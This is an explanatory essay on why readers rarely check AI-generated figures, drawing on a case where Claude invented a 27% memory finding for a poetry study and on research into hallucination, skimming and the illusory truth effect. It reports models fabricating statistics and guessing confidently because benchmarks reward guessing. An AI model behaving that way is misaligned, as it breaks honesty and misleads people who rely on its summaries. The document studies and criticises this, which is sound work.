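# Why people do not check AI-generated content, and whether corrections in comments change their minds

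## What checking an AI-written figure involves

An AI summary is an answer written by a language model and shown above a list of web links or in place of one. Search engines put these summaries at the top of many result pages (Google calls its version AI Overview), and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude reply with one when someone asks about a fact or a document. The summaries often contain figures. A reader can check a figure, leave it to someone else to check it and post a correction, or accept it without checking.

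In *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, Sam Illingworth (2026) describes asking Claude in April 2026 to summarise a research paper. The summary included a false claim that the paper had proved poetry boosts memory by 27%, which Illingworth recognised because he had written the paper. He is a professor of critical AI literacy who studies how people interact with generative AI, according to the *Sam Illingworth Bio* on his website, so he was better placed than most to catch an error. Even so, he thinks he could not have spotted this one from the summary alone if the paper had been somebody else's.

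Illingworth and Jack's *Rhyme and reason* (2018) reports on poetry workshops with two community groups, one in Manchester for people living with mental health needs and one in Bristol for asylum seekers and refugees. The participants wrote poems about environmental change, and the two researchers chose five of them to interpret. The study is qualitative and does not measure anything. Nobody took a memory test, so no score could have risen by 27%. The only percentage in the text is the share of the world's people who live in towns and cities, just over 53%. The summary also gave the wrong year, 2019.

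One answer is not enough to tell how common such errors are, and Illingworth finds them much rarer now. But the case is simple enough to work out what someone who did not know the paper would have had to do to check the answer.

### From the figure to a corrected belief

Checking means comparing a claim with evidence outside the text it appears in. Rereading the summary or deciding that it sounds right does not count. Illingworth gives his readers a chatbot prompt to request the title, author, year, link and exact sentence behind every number, but he warns that a model can invent all of these too. The prompt gives the reader a source to look up, and she starts checking when she opens it.

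Before that, the stranger would have had to read closely enough to notice that the 27% was a measurable claim, and then doubt it. She had little reason to doubt it, since people do use rhymes to remember things and 27% is neither tiny nor enormous. The year was wrong, but that would have alerted only someone who already knew the right one.

Next she has to decide whether a check is worth the effort. By Illingworth's estimate, looking up one figure in its source costs roughly two minutes, or perhaps ten if she also reads the surrounding material. That is little time for someone about to put the number in a lecture, but it may seem like a lot to someone who is idly curious and faces no consequences for being wrong. At two minutes each, checking ten figures in a summary would take twenty minutes.

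Finding the source would have been easy in this case, since the paper is free to read in the journal. It would have been much harder if the claim had reached her without a title, as "research shows that poetry boosts memory by 27%". She could have searched only for the claim itself, and might have found only other people repeating it.

The reader then has to compare the figure with the paper. The first page lists "Qualitative research" among the keywords, which would make a reader with some training suspicious at once. Anyone else would have to read ten pages or search them for the percent sign. Showing that a figure is missing takes more work than showing that it is wrong. A reader can check the false 2019 against the first page, but has to go through the whole paper to establish that nothing in it corresponds to the 27%. A reader who looked only for the number would also miss overclaiming,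 the fault Illingworth now meets most, in which the source is real but the summary goes further than the source does, for example by turning a correlation into a cause.

Finally, she has to keep the corrected belief. If poetry and memory come up in conversation a month later and she remembers the 27% but not that it was false, the correction no longer helps her.

That makes six steps, and readers can drop out at any of them. If 70% of the readers who reach each step get past it, only about 12% complete all six (0.7^6 ≈ 0.12). The 70% is an assumption, and the real rates will differ a good deal between steps (here the doubting was hard and the finding easy). Still, the calculation suggests why a fairly careful public could let most false figures pass. Illingworth shortens the sequence by asking for the source of every number he intends to repeat, whether or not it looks odd, so he doesn't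 need to doubt a number before checking it.

Someone else can also check the figure for the reader. That person notices the figure, doubts it, finds the paper, compares the two and posts a comment under the text. The reader then only has to see the comment, believe it and remember it. This is efficient when it works, because one author or specialist can save thousands of strangers two minutes each. It could not have worked for Claude's answer, which appeared in a private conversation where nobody else could comment. Illingworth published his correction in his newsletter seven months later. An AI-written figure can attract comments only after someone puts it in a public post, and by then readers may not know that a model wrote it. The commenter may also be wrong. A reader who cannot judge the 27% may not be able to judge a stranger's denial of it either, although a link to the paper would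 help.

### Misinformation and overreliance

The 27% figure was misinformation, which is false or misleading information, regardless of the intent of the person sharing it. Nobody in this case set out to deceive. If Illingworth had known less and repeated the figure in good faith, he would still have been spreading misinformation.

Believing a wrong figure from an AI system is a form of overreliance. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) defines overreliance as relying on language models beyond what their capabilities warrant, either by accepting incorrect output or by handing over decisions that people should have kept. The first kind is the one that matters for a figure in a summary. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) gives the example of a doctor who wrongly accepts an AI diagnosis without asking whether it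 fits the patient's symptoms. By this definition, if two readers accept figures without checking them and only one figure is wrong, only the reader who accepted that figure has overrelied. To measure overreliance, a researcher therefore has to know which of the unchecked answers were wrong.

### Why a model writes a figure that has no source

A language model first learns to produce fluent text by predicting the next word in a huge amount of it. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) stresses that this text carries no labels marking statements as true or false. Spelling, grammar and the tone of a scientific abstract follow constantly recurring patterns, so the model learns them well, but isolated facts follow no pattern. OpenAI compares this to a program that learns from labelled pet photographs. The program can learn to sort cats from dogs reliably, but if each label is the pet's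 birthday, it will keep making mistakes however advanced it is, because nothing in a photograph shows the date.

Researchers call the resulting plausible falsehoods hallucinations. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) prove that a model's error rate when writing statements is at least roughly twice its error rate when judging whether a given statement is valid. In a simplified setting, this implies that a model trained only to predict the next word should get wrong at least the share of facts that appeared exactly once in its training text. If 20% of birthdays appeared exactly once, for example, the model should give false answers on at least 20% of birthdays. Models rarely get the capitals of countries wrong, since these appear many times. The findings of a single specialist paper presumably appear rarely, so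 models are more likely to get them wrong.

A model can still reply that it does not know. Developers train models to do this, with partial success, but most of the tests they use to compare models reward guessing. A test that counts only correct answers gives no points for "I don't know", while a random guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning one. If a wrong answer lost L points and a right one earned one point, guessing would raise the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeded L/(1 + L), which is 50% for a penalty of one point and 75% for a penalty of three. Most popular tests have no penalty, so any guess that might be right raises the expected score. In OpenAI's own figures for a set of factual questions, its older o4-mini model answered nearly everything and got 24% right and 75% wrong. A newer small model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, declined 52% of the questions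 and got 22% right and 26% wrong. The older model ranks slightly higher on accuracy.

The guesses also tend to be precise. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, an earlier version of the same work, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) observe that a bluff about a date is more likely to be "September 30" than "Sometime in autumn".

Nobody has traced the computation behind this answer, so any explanation of why it gave a percentage for a paper about poems is partly conjecture. Medical researchers also use models to extract data from published studies. *Data extraction methods for systematic review (semi)automation*, a review of the literature on this practice up to 2024, includes reports of models that made up participant numbers. Models specially trained on randomised trials supplied the details expected of a trial even when the paper was not about one. A model summarising "a study" may add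 an effect size for a similar reason, since so many studies have one.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) offers another clue. It examined the internal workings of an older model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, which declined to answer by default. Signals associated with a familiar name switched that default off. Sometimes this happened when the model had no information beyond the name, and it then made up a plausible answer. A recognisable paper title might have the same effect, though Illingworth used a later model.

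He does not mention whether he attached the paper to his request. *Fostering effective hybrid human-LLM reasoning and decision making* distinguishes answers that contradict facts about the world from answers that depart from the text the user supplied. The model was filling a gap if he did not attach the paper, and adding to a document it could have used if he did, but the reader's remedy is the same in both cases.

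Better number skills may not reduce these errors. *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (2026) compared a model given extra training on financial language with one given the same training plus training in handling numbers. The second was better at arithmetic but wrote more unsupported figures. To rule out the amount of training as the cause, the researchers trained a third model on an equally large amount of financial language alone, and its rate of unsupported figures fell on the most basic measure. Their explanation is that the number training taught the model how to write figures but not when to leave them out.

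A model therefore produces correct and unsupported figures by the same process, in the same grammar and tone. Illingworth calls a number like 27% "the kind of detail that makes a sentence feel checked". Bad spelling or clumsy phrasing may warn readers that a human writer was careless, but training removes those faults from a model first, and the errors that remain are not visible in the text. Web search and other techniques reduce these errors, and Illingworth reports that invented references have almost stopped in his own use. But Kalai and colleagues argue that their analysis also covers models that search, and some questions have no findable answer.

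### What surveys, browsing records and experiments can show

Many people may face this problem. In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults, conducted from 17 to 23 February 2026, six in ten said they read AI summaries in search results, three in ten said they did not, and 10% were not sure (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*). The share who said they read them was 72% among adults under 30 and 38% among those aged 65 and over, according to Pew's *A majority of Americans overall say they read AI search summaries*.

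Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans say they read AI summaries* counts everyone who "ever" reads them, whether they read half of one last winter or read ten a day. Pew Research Center's *Americans have mixed feelings about AI summaries in search results* describes an earlier survey in which 65% of adults came across such summaries at least sometimes. The two results don't show a decline, because coming across a summary is not the same as reading it. Surveys also record only what people remember and are willing to report, as the 10% who were unsure illustrate. Surveys on how often people check have a further weakness, because most of us would like to have the habit and may overstate it.

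Browsing records don't rely on people's memory of what they read. Researchers log which pages consenting volunteers open, how long they stay, and which links they follow. From these logs, they can calculate how often readers click the sources that an AI summary cites. A log could show that a reader opened *Rhyme and reason* and stayed for forty seconds, but not whether she looked for the 27% or what she believed when she left. A reader who didn't click may still have checked the figure by asking a colleague or using another device.

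Finding out what causes a reader to accept or reject a figure requires an experiment. A researcher could plant the 27% figure in a summary and randomly assign half the participants to see a correcting comment and the other half to see none. Any difference in belief between the groups would then be due to the comment or to chance. Because the researcher knows which answers are false, an experiment can also measure overreliance directly. Some studies combine methods. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, for example, recorded how often participants chose to use an AI system's predictions and also asked them how much they relied on it. Experiments are somewhat artificial, because participants know they are in a study and read a text that somebody has given them. If the researcher then asks whether the figure in it is right, the question draws their attention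 to the figure and probably prompts some doubt about it.

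## Reading: what skimming leaves out

A reader has to see a figure and the words that explain what it measures before she can doubt it. Many people skim for the gist and leave parts of the text unread. They probably see the figure, because writers like to put it in a headline or an opening sentence, but they are more likely to miss the details that follow.

### How skimmers decide what to skip

Duggan and Payne (2009), in *Text Skimming*, explain skimming as a form of satisficing, Herbert Simon's 1956 term for accepting the first option that is good enough, such as an offer on a house, instead of holding out for the best one. Wilkinson, Reader and Payne (2012), in *Adaptive browsing*, extend the idea from a single decision to one that a reader makes repeatedly. She reads a paragraph until the rate at which she is learning from it drops below some threshold, then jumps to the start of the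 next. If time is short, she sets the threshold higher and jumps sooner.

When she follows this rule, she guesses from a paragraph's dull start that the rest, which she hasn't read, will be dull too. She is often right, because most writers put the main point first.

To test how well skimming works, Duggan and Payne gave 32 students two magazine articles of just over 3,000 words each, with a little over five minutes per article. To finish an article in that time, the students would have had to read 600 words a minute, while a normal speed is about 225. Each student skimmed one article. For the other, they were given only the first or second half and read it straight through at normal speed. Afterwards the students judged 54 statements about the whole article as true or false. Some statements covered points that a separate group of students had rated as important, some covered details that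 group had rated as minor, and others required an inference from the text.

Skimmers accepted 83% of the true statements about important points, compared with 67% for people who had read half the article. Both groups accepted just under 30% of the false ones. On minor details, skimmers accepted more of the true statements (70% against 61%) but also more of the false ones (40% against 32%), so they were hardly better at telling true statements from false ones. They had no reliable advantage on inferences either.

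Duggan and Payne then repeated the test with new students and different comparison groups. The table gives the average scores for telling true statements from false ones, measured as d′, where guessing gives a score of 0.

| What the comparison group read | Important points: skimmers / comparison group | Minor details: skimmers / comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| First or second half of the article | 1.67 / 1.13 | 0.92 / 0.86 |
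| First half of every paragraph | 1.42 / 1.27 | 0.85 / 0.83 |
| Second half of every paragraph | 1.42 / 1.21 | 0.85 / 0.61 |
| Half of a website with few links between pages | 1.19 / 1.22 | 0.67 / 0.76 |
| Half of a website with more links between pages | 1.44 / 1.05 | 0.65 / 0.89 |

Only the differences for important points in the first and last rows are statistically reliable. Skimming never reliably improved or harmed memory for details, but the skimmers were compared with people who had missed half the article. Someone with time to read all of it would presumably have remembered more than either group.

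Skimmers also had no clear advantage over people who read half of every paragraph. Duggan and Payne infer that skimming helps mainly by spreading a reader's time across the whole text, and less by leading her to the most important sentences. In *Skim reading by satisficing* (2011), they reanalysed the eye movements from this experiment and concluded that skimmers did direct their attention to the most important information and remembered more as a result. On either account, a skimmer would probably miss the sample size behind a statistic, because it usually comes late in a paragraph and looks like a minor detail.

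The eye movements fit the satisficing rule fairly well. Skimmers spent longer on the first half of a paragraph than on the second, and longer on paragraphs near the top of a page than on those further down.

In two of the four experiments, skimmers were also more likely than the comparison group, who had read half the article, to answer "True", whether or not the statement was true. Perhaps the skimmers felt they had covered the article because they had opened about nine of its eleven pages, while the comparison group knew how much they had missed and were cautious. If skimming an AI summary has the same effect, readers may agree too easily that it named a source or that the figure was recent.

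### A figure without its details

Duggan and Payne did not test memory for statistics separately, so applying their results to statistics is an extrapolation. The paragraph below is an invented example in the style of an AI summary. Bold type marks what a skimmer would probably take away.

> **Lunchtime walks cut sick leave by 40%**, which makes them one of the cheapest health measures an employer can introduce. Staff who walk together also report **better sleep and concentration**, and many feel closer to their colleagues. The 40% figure comes from a 2011 pilot at a Danish insurance company, in which 60 volunteers took an average of three days' sick leave over one winter, while colleagues who had not signed up took five. Only absences of one or two days became rarer, and the company has not published its data.

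A skimmer concludes that walking at lunchtime keeps employees healthy. Someone who reads on learns that the 40% amounts to two days per person over one winter, in 2011. Only 60 people took the walks, all of them volunteers. Healthy people are presumably more likely to volunteer for a daily walk, so the walks may not have caused the difference. Longer illnesses were as common as before, and nobody outside the company can inspect the data.

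She can work all of this out without leaving the page. She still has to check it, since the model may have made up the Danish pilot too. But unlike the skimmer, who has only the claim, she has reasons to doubt the figure and something to search for.

Sometimes a summary leaves out details such as the sample size. That is a warning sign, but a skimmer can't use it, because she would have to read the whole summary to know that the detail is missing. Even if she reads every word, she may miss an error, including one she knows enough to spot (a failure psychologists call a semantic illusion).

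### How people read AI answers

People may read AI summaries more thoroughly than the students in Manchester read about hypnosis, because the summaries are far shorter than a magazine article and people usually read them without a countdown clock. In *An Eye Tracking Study*, Allawati, McKay and colleagues (2026) recorded the eye movements of 36 people in a Melbourne laboratory in November and December 2025. Each participant did ten search tasks with no time limit, one of which was to find out how much the average American gives to charity in a year. The researchers supplied the search terms and an imitation Google results page, with an AI summary above ten ordinary results.

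On average, participants looked at the summary for 27.3 seconds and at all ten results together for 14.8 seconds, although the results contained 2.8 times as many words. All 36 participants looked at the first result at some point, and 25 looked at the tenth. But they spent four times as long on the part of the page visible without scrolling as on the rest, although the rest was slightly larger. Cursor movements from 846,000 American search sessions in February and March 2026 also suggest that summaries hold people's attention. Search Engine Journal reports that users stayed on Google longer when a summary appeared. However, a cursor is only a rough guide to where someone is looking.

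The average participant looked at the summary for 27 seconds, or about 170 milliseconds per word. Reading at 225 words a minute takes about 267 milliseconds per word, so they spent roughly two-thirds of the time it would normally take to read the whole summary. The true gap is probably smaller, because the measure leaves out the moments when the eyes are moving, and 26 of the 36 participants had a master's degree or a doctorate and may read fast. Still, some participants must have been skimming.

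The researchers removed the source links from the summaries for technical reasons, so their data cannot show whether people look at such links. But at least some readers notice when a source is missing. Four participants complained in writing that the summary did not cite its sources, and eight mentioned a need to check AI summaries.

Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, studied chatbot answers instead of search pages. They used webcams to track the gaze of 59 paid online workers, who questioned chatbots about topics they had picked from a list. People paid the most attention to the early part of an answer. They soon reached the end of a short answer and reread it, but spent more of their time near the beginning of a long one and moved on slowly. Individuals differed sharply, and some barely read the answers. Such people are probably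 underrepresented in the data, because the researchers excluded another 24 workers who had looked at too little of the text or written weak summaries of it.

*Most users only read a third of Google’s AI Overviews*, from Search Engine Land, describes a usability study by Kevin Indig and Eric van Buskirk in which the median scroll depth inside Google's summaries was 30%. The study covered 70 users and eight search tasks, according to PPC Land's *Most users only read top third of Google AI Overviews* (2025). The sample is small, and scroll depth measures how much of a summary appeared on the screen, not how much people read.

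People may skim a single page differently from a long article. In *One page of text*, Strukelj and Niehorster (2018) compared skimming with regular reading of one page. Skimmers skipped more words and understood less, but they spread their time evenly down the page instead of concentrating on the top. So a reader may well look at the last sentence of a short AI summary and still miss the word "volunteers" in it, and may never reach the last sentence of a long answer.

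### Sharing without reading

Some people share a text without opening it. Sundar and colleagues (2024), in *Sharing without clicking on news in social media*, analysed more than 35 million public Facebook posts containing links from 2017 to 2020. People shared around 75% of the forwarded links without clicking on them. Facebook had shown them the headline and a short blurb. They shared without clicking more often when the content was politically extreme and when it matched their own politics.

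Meta's fact-checking partners had identified 2,969 of the links as leading to false content, and users shared those links more than 41 million times without clicking on them, according to Penn State, Sundar's university.

Like browsing records, these aggregate data record clicks, not reading, and some people may have seen the article on a newspaper's own site before sharing it on Facebook. The posts also date from before ChatGPT and linked to news and public affairs, so 75% is not an estimate for AI-written text. But the result suggests how a figure in a headline can spread through people who never saw the qualification in the fourth paragraph. If the publisher later corrects the article, people who share it without opening it will miss the correction too.

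### What readers and page designers can change

Skimming is usually a sensible response to having too much to read. Duggan and Payne found that people who skimmed an article picked up more of its main points than people who read half of it carefully. People also seem to adjust their reading quite well to what they need from it. Wilkinson and colleagues let students browse several texts about the human heart without telling them which were difficult. Students with less time spent more of it on the easier texts, and those preparing for a harder test shifted towards the harder ones.

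Someone who skims the paragraph out of idle curiosity about lunchtime walks doesn't need to know about the Danish insurance company. If she later wants to put the 40% in a presentation, that detail matters, but she may feel that she has already read the paragraph.

At that point she should go back to the text around the figure. In the invented example, reading the two sentences she skipped would take about 15 seconds at normal speed. She needs to find out what the number counts, when it was measured and among how many people, what exceptions apply, and where it comes from. If any of this is missing from the summary, she knows what to look for in the source.

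Page designers can put these details where skimmers will see them. "In a 2011 pilot, 60 volunteers took two fewer days of sick leave than their colleagues" gives the date, the sample and the unit in 16 words, and it could open the paragraph in place of the 40%. Shorter answers should help too, since Chang and colleagues found that people reach the end of them quickly. On longer pages, navigation matters. Duggan and Payne found that skimming improved memory for the important points of a website only in the version that let readers move directly from one section to the next, and they advise designers to provide such links.

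Sundar suggests adding "friction" to sharing, for example by requiring people to confirm first that they have read the full text. He concedes that this conflicts with the usual aim of making everything easy to use, as Advanced Science News' *Study finds 75% of Facebook links shared without clicking or reading* reports. People could also falsely confirm that they have read the text. The Facebook data cannot show whether such a prompt would work, so a platform would have to test it on a random group of users and see whether they opened more of the links they shared.

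## Judging the text: why fluent writing seems true

A reader who has read the whole paragraph, including the sample size, still has to decide whether to believe it, and often does so without noticing. One reason may be processing fluency, psychologists' term for how easy a text feels to read and understand.

### How ease turns into belief

In the proposed mechanism, a reader takes in a sentence easily but cannot tell exactly why it was easy, so she treats the ease as a sign that she has met the claim before or that it fits what she already knows. Such claims are usually true, so she believes this one before looking for any evidence.

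*Cognitive processes underlying the repetition-based truth effect* offers some support for this timing. The researchers modelled how long people took to read an item and then to answer "true" or "false". Participants read repeated items faster than new ones and leaned towards "true". The analysis also suggests that they started weighing the answer while still reading.

It is often reasonable to trust a statement because it is easy to process. People repeat the correct year of the Apollo 11 Moon landing far more often than all the wrong years combined, so the correct year is the one that sounds familiar. A peer reviewer of a 2026 meta-analysis argues in the published *Peer Review File* that ease goes along with coherence, social consensus and agreement with one's own knowledge, which are all decent grounds for belief. The reviewer adds that people are bad at noticing where the ease comes from,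 and that a readable font can produce it too.

An invented example shows how the cue can lose its value. Suppose that half of the claims a reader meets are true, and that 60% of the true ones and 30% of the false ones feel easy. A claim that feels easy is then true with a probability of 60/(60 + 30), or two in three. Now suppose that a language model writes all the claims, and 90% of them feel easy whether they are true or false. The probability is 90/(90 + 90), or one in two, which is what she would have said before reading. In general, the odds that an easy claim is true are the odds beforehand multiplied by this ratio:

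P(feels easy | true) / P(feels easy | false)

When a machine writes true and false claims equally well, the ratio falls towards 1. It probably doesn't reach 1, because a false claim can still clash with something the reader knows. If the model is right 95% of the time, a reader who believes everything it writes will also be right 95% of the time, but the ease of the prose won't help her find the other 5%.

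### Repetition

The best evidence that people confuse ease with truth comes from experiments on repetition. *That’s just like, your opinion, man* describes one of the first, which Hasher and colleagues ran in 1977. Participants rated the validity of true and false statements, such as "Divorce is found only in technically advanced societies", and did so again two and four weeks later with a mixture of old and new statements. They rated the repeated statements as more valid than the new ones, even when the statements were false. This tendency is called the illusory truth effect.

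Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, pooled 366 results from 182 studies with 31,184 participants. They estimate the effect at g = 0.37 (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.44), where g is the difference between the average truth ratings of repeated and new statements, divided by the standard deviation of the ratings. If the ratings follow a bell curve, the average repeated statement is rated higher than about 64% of new ones. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, which suggests that some studies that found little or no effect were never published. The estimate of 0.37 already corrects for this. Almost all the research comes from Europe and North America.

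The size of the effect depends heavily on what people do when they first encounter the statement. It was 0.47 when they only read or heard it and 0.42 when they did something irrelevant, such as rating how interesting it was. When they had to judge whether it was true, the effect shrank to 0.10, with a confidence interval that includes zero. So a reader who asks whether a figure is true when she first sees it may be less swayed by its familiarity later. Ye and colleagues note that this protection seems to wear off after about two days.

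Rewording the claim does not seem to weaken the effect. The estimated effect was 0.63 when repetitions kept only the gist and 0.36 when they were word for word, although the first estimate comes from just 16 results and the difference is not statistically reliable. This matters for AI text because two chatbots will rarely word a claim the same way. If someone reads in a summary that poetry boosts memory by 27% and later sees "27% better recall" on a colleague's slide, the slide may feel like confirmation, even if the colleague got the number from the same summary.

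A single answer can also repeat a claim. The invented paragraph about lunchtime walks mentions its 40% figure twice in four sentences. Studies that tested people straight after the first exposure also found an effect of repetition (0.46), so repeating a figure within an answer might make it a little more believable. Those experiments used separate statements, so applying their results to a single answer is an extrapolation.

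The effect was 0.17 for news headlines, compared with 0.41 for ordinary statements. Ye and colleagues suggest that the look of a social media post may make readers wary, and that many of the headlines were not chosen to be ambiguous. An AI summary consists mostly of plain factual sentences and looks more like the ordinary statements, so I expect 0.41 to be the better guide, though the meta-analysis does not test this.

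*The illusory certainty* (Stump, Voss and Rummel, 2024) found that people were also more confident in their judgements of repeated information, whether or not it was true.

Not everyone thinks that ease alone makes a claim seem true. According to referential theory, people judge a claim by how many connected memories it activates and how well these fit together, and repetition strengthens the connections. The two explanations are compatible, and both allow a false claim to seem true the first time people see it. The 27% claim, for instance, fits what people already know about rhymes before anyone has repeated it.

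### When the reader knows better

Fazio and colleagues (2015) found in *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth* that repeating a statement made people believe it more, even when they knew it was false. Researchers had long assumed that repetition matters only when people do not know the answer. The study included statements that participants could be expected to know were true or false, and the researchers checked afterwards what each person actually knew. They call the effect knowledge neglect, which means that people fail to use what they know because the text is so easy to process.

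They explained it with a model in which ease comes first. Let F be the probability that ease settles the matter, K the probability that the reader retrieves the relevant fact, and G the probability that she guesses "true" when she has nothing to go on. For a false statement, the two possible orders give these probabilities of answering "true":

- Knowledge first: (1 − K) × [F + (1 − F) × G]
- Ease first: F + (1 − F) × (1 − K) × G

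Suppose a reader has a 90% chance of knowing that a claim is false (K = 0.9) and accepts it half the time when she has to guess (G = 0.5). Repetition raises the chance that she judges the claim by how easy it is to process (F) from 0.1 to 0.3. If she checks her knowledge first, her chance of accepting the falsehood rises from 5.5% to 6.5%. If she goes by ease first, it rises from 14.5% to 33.5%.

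The ease-first model fitted the 2015 data better, but newer work has weakened the case for it. *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) refined both models and found that they explained the existing data about equally well. The researchers then ran two experiments to tell them apart. In one, 198 people judged 120 statements, half of which they had seen before. Repetition had an effect of d = 0.37 on true statements (d is similar to g), 0.25 on plausible false ones and 0.17 on wildly implausible ones. The knowledge-first model fitted these results well and the ease-first model fitted them badly.

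In the other experiment, 126 students saw a hint before each statement. The helpful hint for "Helicopter is an airplane without an engine", for example, was that helicopters need fuel and gliders do not. Helpful hints made the students much better at telling true from false, but did not reduce the effect of repetition. The knowledge-first model again fitted better. I think this means that people usually rely on what they know when it comes to mind, but that repetition still affects their judgment.

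The dispute makes no difference for most figures in AI summaries. A reader unfamiliar with Illingworth's paper, for example, knows nothing about its results, so K is zero and both formulas reduce to F + (1 − F) × G, which means she can rely only on ease and guesswork.

### Clear type and ugly type

If ease of reading itself produces belief, it should do so without repetition. In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) showed students statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read against a white background. According to a summary in a University of Michigan database, 229 students each judged 32 statements. They judged the hard-to-read statements true about as often as chance would predict, and the easy-to-read ones more often.

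Colour contrast had only a small effect on whether people judged a statement to be true. Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2016), in *The differential effects of fluency due to repetition*, estimated it at d = 0.13, about a third of the current estimate for repetition, and it may be even smaller. *Revisiting the Effect of Discrepant Perceptual Fluency on Truth Judgments* reports two online studies in which people read high-contrast statements faster but did not believe them more. When the researchers combined these results with earlier ones, the effect looked less robust than psychologists had thought.

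This does not prove that visual ease matters less than other kinds of ease. The reviewer in the *Peer Review File* objects that comparing colour with repetition is fair only if both make reading easier by the same amount, and experimenters have not matched them.

A more famous, opposing claim is that hard-to-read type makes people think more carefully. It comes from a 2007 experiment by Alter and colleagues, in which 40 Princeton students took a three-question test with tempting wrong answers. In one question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Students who read the test in a normal font averaged 1.90 correct answers, while those who read it in a faint, awkward font averaged 2.45.

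Meyer, Frederick and colleagues (2015), in *Disfluent Fonts Don’t Help People Solve Math Problems*, pooled that experiment with 16 attempts to repeat it, for a total of 7,367 participants. The average scores were 1.43 with normal type and 1.42 with hard-to-read type. None of the 16 repeats found a significant benefit from hard-to-read type. The original result came entirely from one question, which 16 of the 20 students given hard-to-read type solved, compared with 4 of the 20 given normal type. Another sample of Princeton students solved that question half the time, so the students given normal type had probably just done unusually badly.

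Meyer and colleagues also found no benefit among cleverer participants. Sirota, Theodoropoulou and Juanchich (2020), in *Disfluent fonts do not help people to solve math and non-math problems*, later found that the reader's skill with numbers made no difference to the font's effect. People take slightly longer over hard-to-read questions, 53 seconds instead of 50 in the pooled data, and a hard-to-read font may help them remember what they read. But printing AI summaries in such a font would probably slow readers down without helping them spot mistakes.

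Repetition reliably makes statements seem truer, while the visual clarity of the text has a weak effect, if any. AI text is distinguished by good grammar and smooth, orderly prose, which these experiments did not test. They varied how often or how clearly people saw a sentence, not how well it was written. The idea that polished prose makes a false figure believable is therefore a plausible extension of the theory, but it has less direct evidence than its popularity suggests. Other features of AI answers, such as their length and the reasons they give, could also raise belief.

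### Length and explanations

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) showed participants answers and explanations from three language models and measured how confident participants were that the answers were right. Participants overestimated the models' accuracy. Longer explanations made participants more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate.

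Ease of reading alone can't explain this result. A longer explanation takes more effort to read, so if ease were the only cue, confidence should have stayed the same or fallen. Perhaps people treat length as a sign of knowledge or care. That has some basis with human writers, who find it hard to fill a page on a subject they know nothing about, but a language model can do it in seconds.

Steyvers distinguishes two problems, according to his university (UC Irvine, 2025). The calibration gap is the difference between how accurate people think a model's answers are and how accurate the model's own confidence indicates they are. The discrimination gap is the difference between how well people tell right answers from wrong ones and how well the model's confidence does. Someone who is 70% confident in every answer from a model that is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but her confidence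 doesn't help her tell which answers are wrong.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) compared different kinds of explanation for AI answers in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. They gave 125 high school graduates difficult maths, physics and chemistry questions that most could understand but not solve, taken from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Each participant judged eight answers from the AI model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement. Some participants saw only the answer. Others also saw the model's reasoning trace (the working it writes out before answering), a summary of the trace, an argument for the answer, or arguments for and against it.

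| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Correct judgements overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that one-sided explanations persuade people without informing them, but I think their numbers support a milder conclusion. An argument for the answer raised acceptance of right answers by about 14 percentage points and of wrong ones by about 4, so people who saw it judged slightly better overall. False trust, which they define as the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was highest (47.3%) among people who saw no explanation. The two-sided version looks best because it was the only one that clearly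 reduced acceptance of wrong answers while raising acceptance of right ones. But each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, and a seven-point difference between groups of that size can easily arise by chance.

After judging each of the AI's answers, participants said whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached it. They said yes for 83% of the arguments in favour of the answer, which a different model had written afterwards, but for only 56.5% of the actual reasoning traces. When they found a trace helpful, they accepted the answer 87% of the time, compared with 36% when they did not, yet they judged it correctly less often (56% against 67%). This is what one would expect if the feeling of understanding leads to belief. However, some may have called a trace helpful because they had already accepted its conclusion.

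### Conversational style

In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar (2026) randomly assigned 477 people to a more or a less conversational version of an AI assistant that gave them false information. People trusted the more conversational version more. Liao and Sundar's explanation is that people tend to think of machines as mechanical and incapable of subjective judgement, and a conversational style makes this prejudice less likely to come to mind. This explanation does not involve ease of reading.

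McVerry (2026) reports in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* that a conversational style raised trust in a chatbot even when its advice was absurd, such as the claim that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. Participants believed they were testing a new health assistant. Sundar suggests that an answer seems tailored when it responds to a person's exact question. That may explain part of the effect, but a conversational style combines several features, and the comparison does not show which of them matter. A chatbot's warmth also bears on whether people check its answers.

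Liao and Sundar also varied the verification tools people were given. One group got none, another saw a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect, a third had to click a button to check the answer before going on, and a fourth could choose whether to click it. The icon alone did not lower trust, which fell only among people who clicked the button. Nearly half of those who had a choice clicked it.

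The people who chose to click may have been more suspicious to begin with, so the group that had to click provides the fairer test. The assistant also gave everyone false information, so any loss of trust counted as an improvement. The experiment therefore cannot show whether the button would help people tell good answers from bad ones or would make them doubt both.

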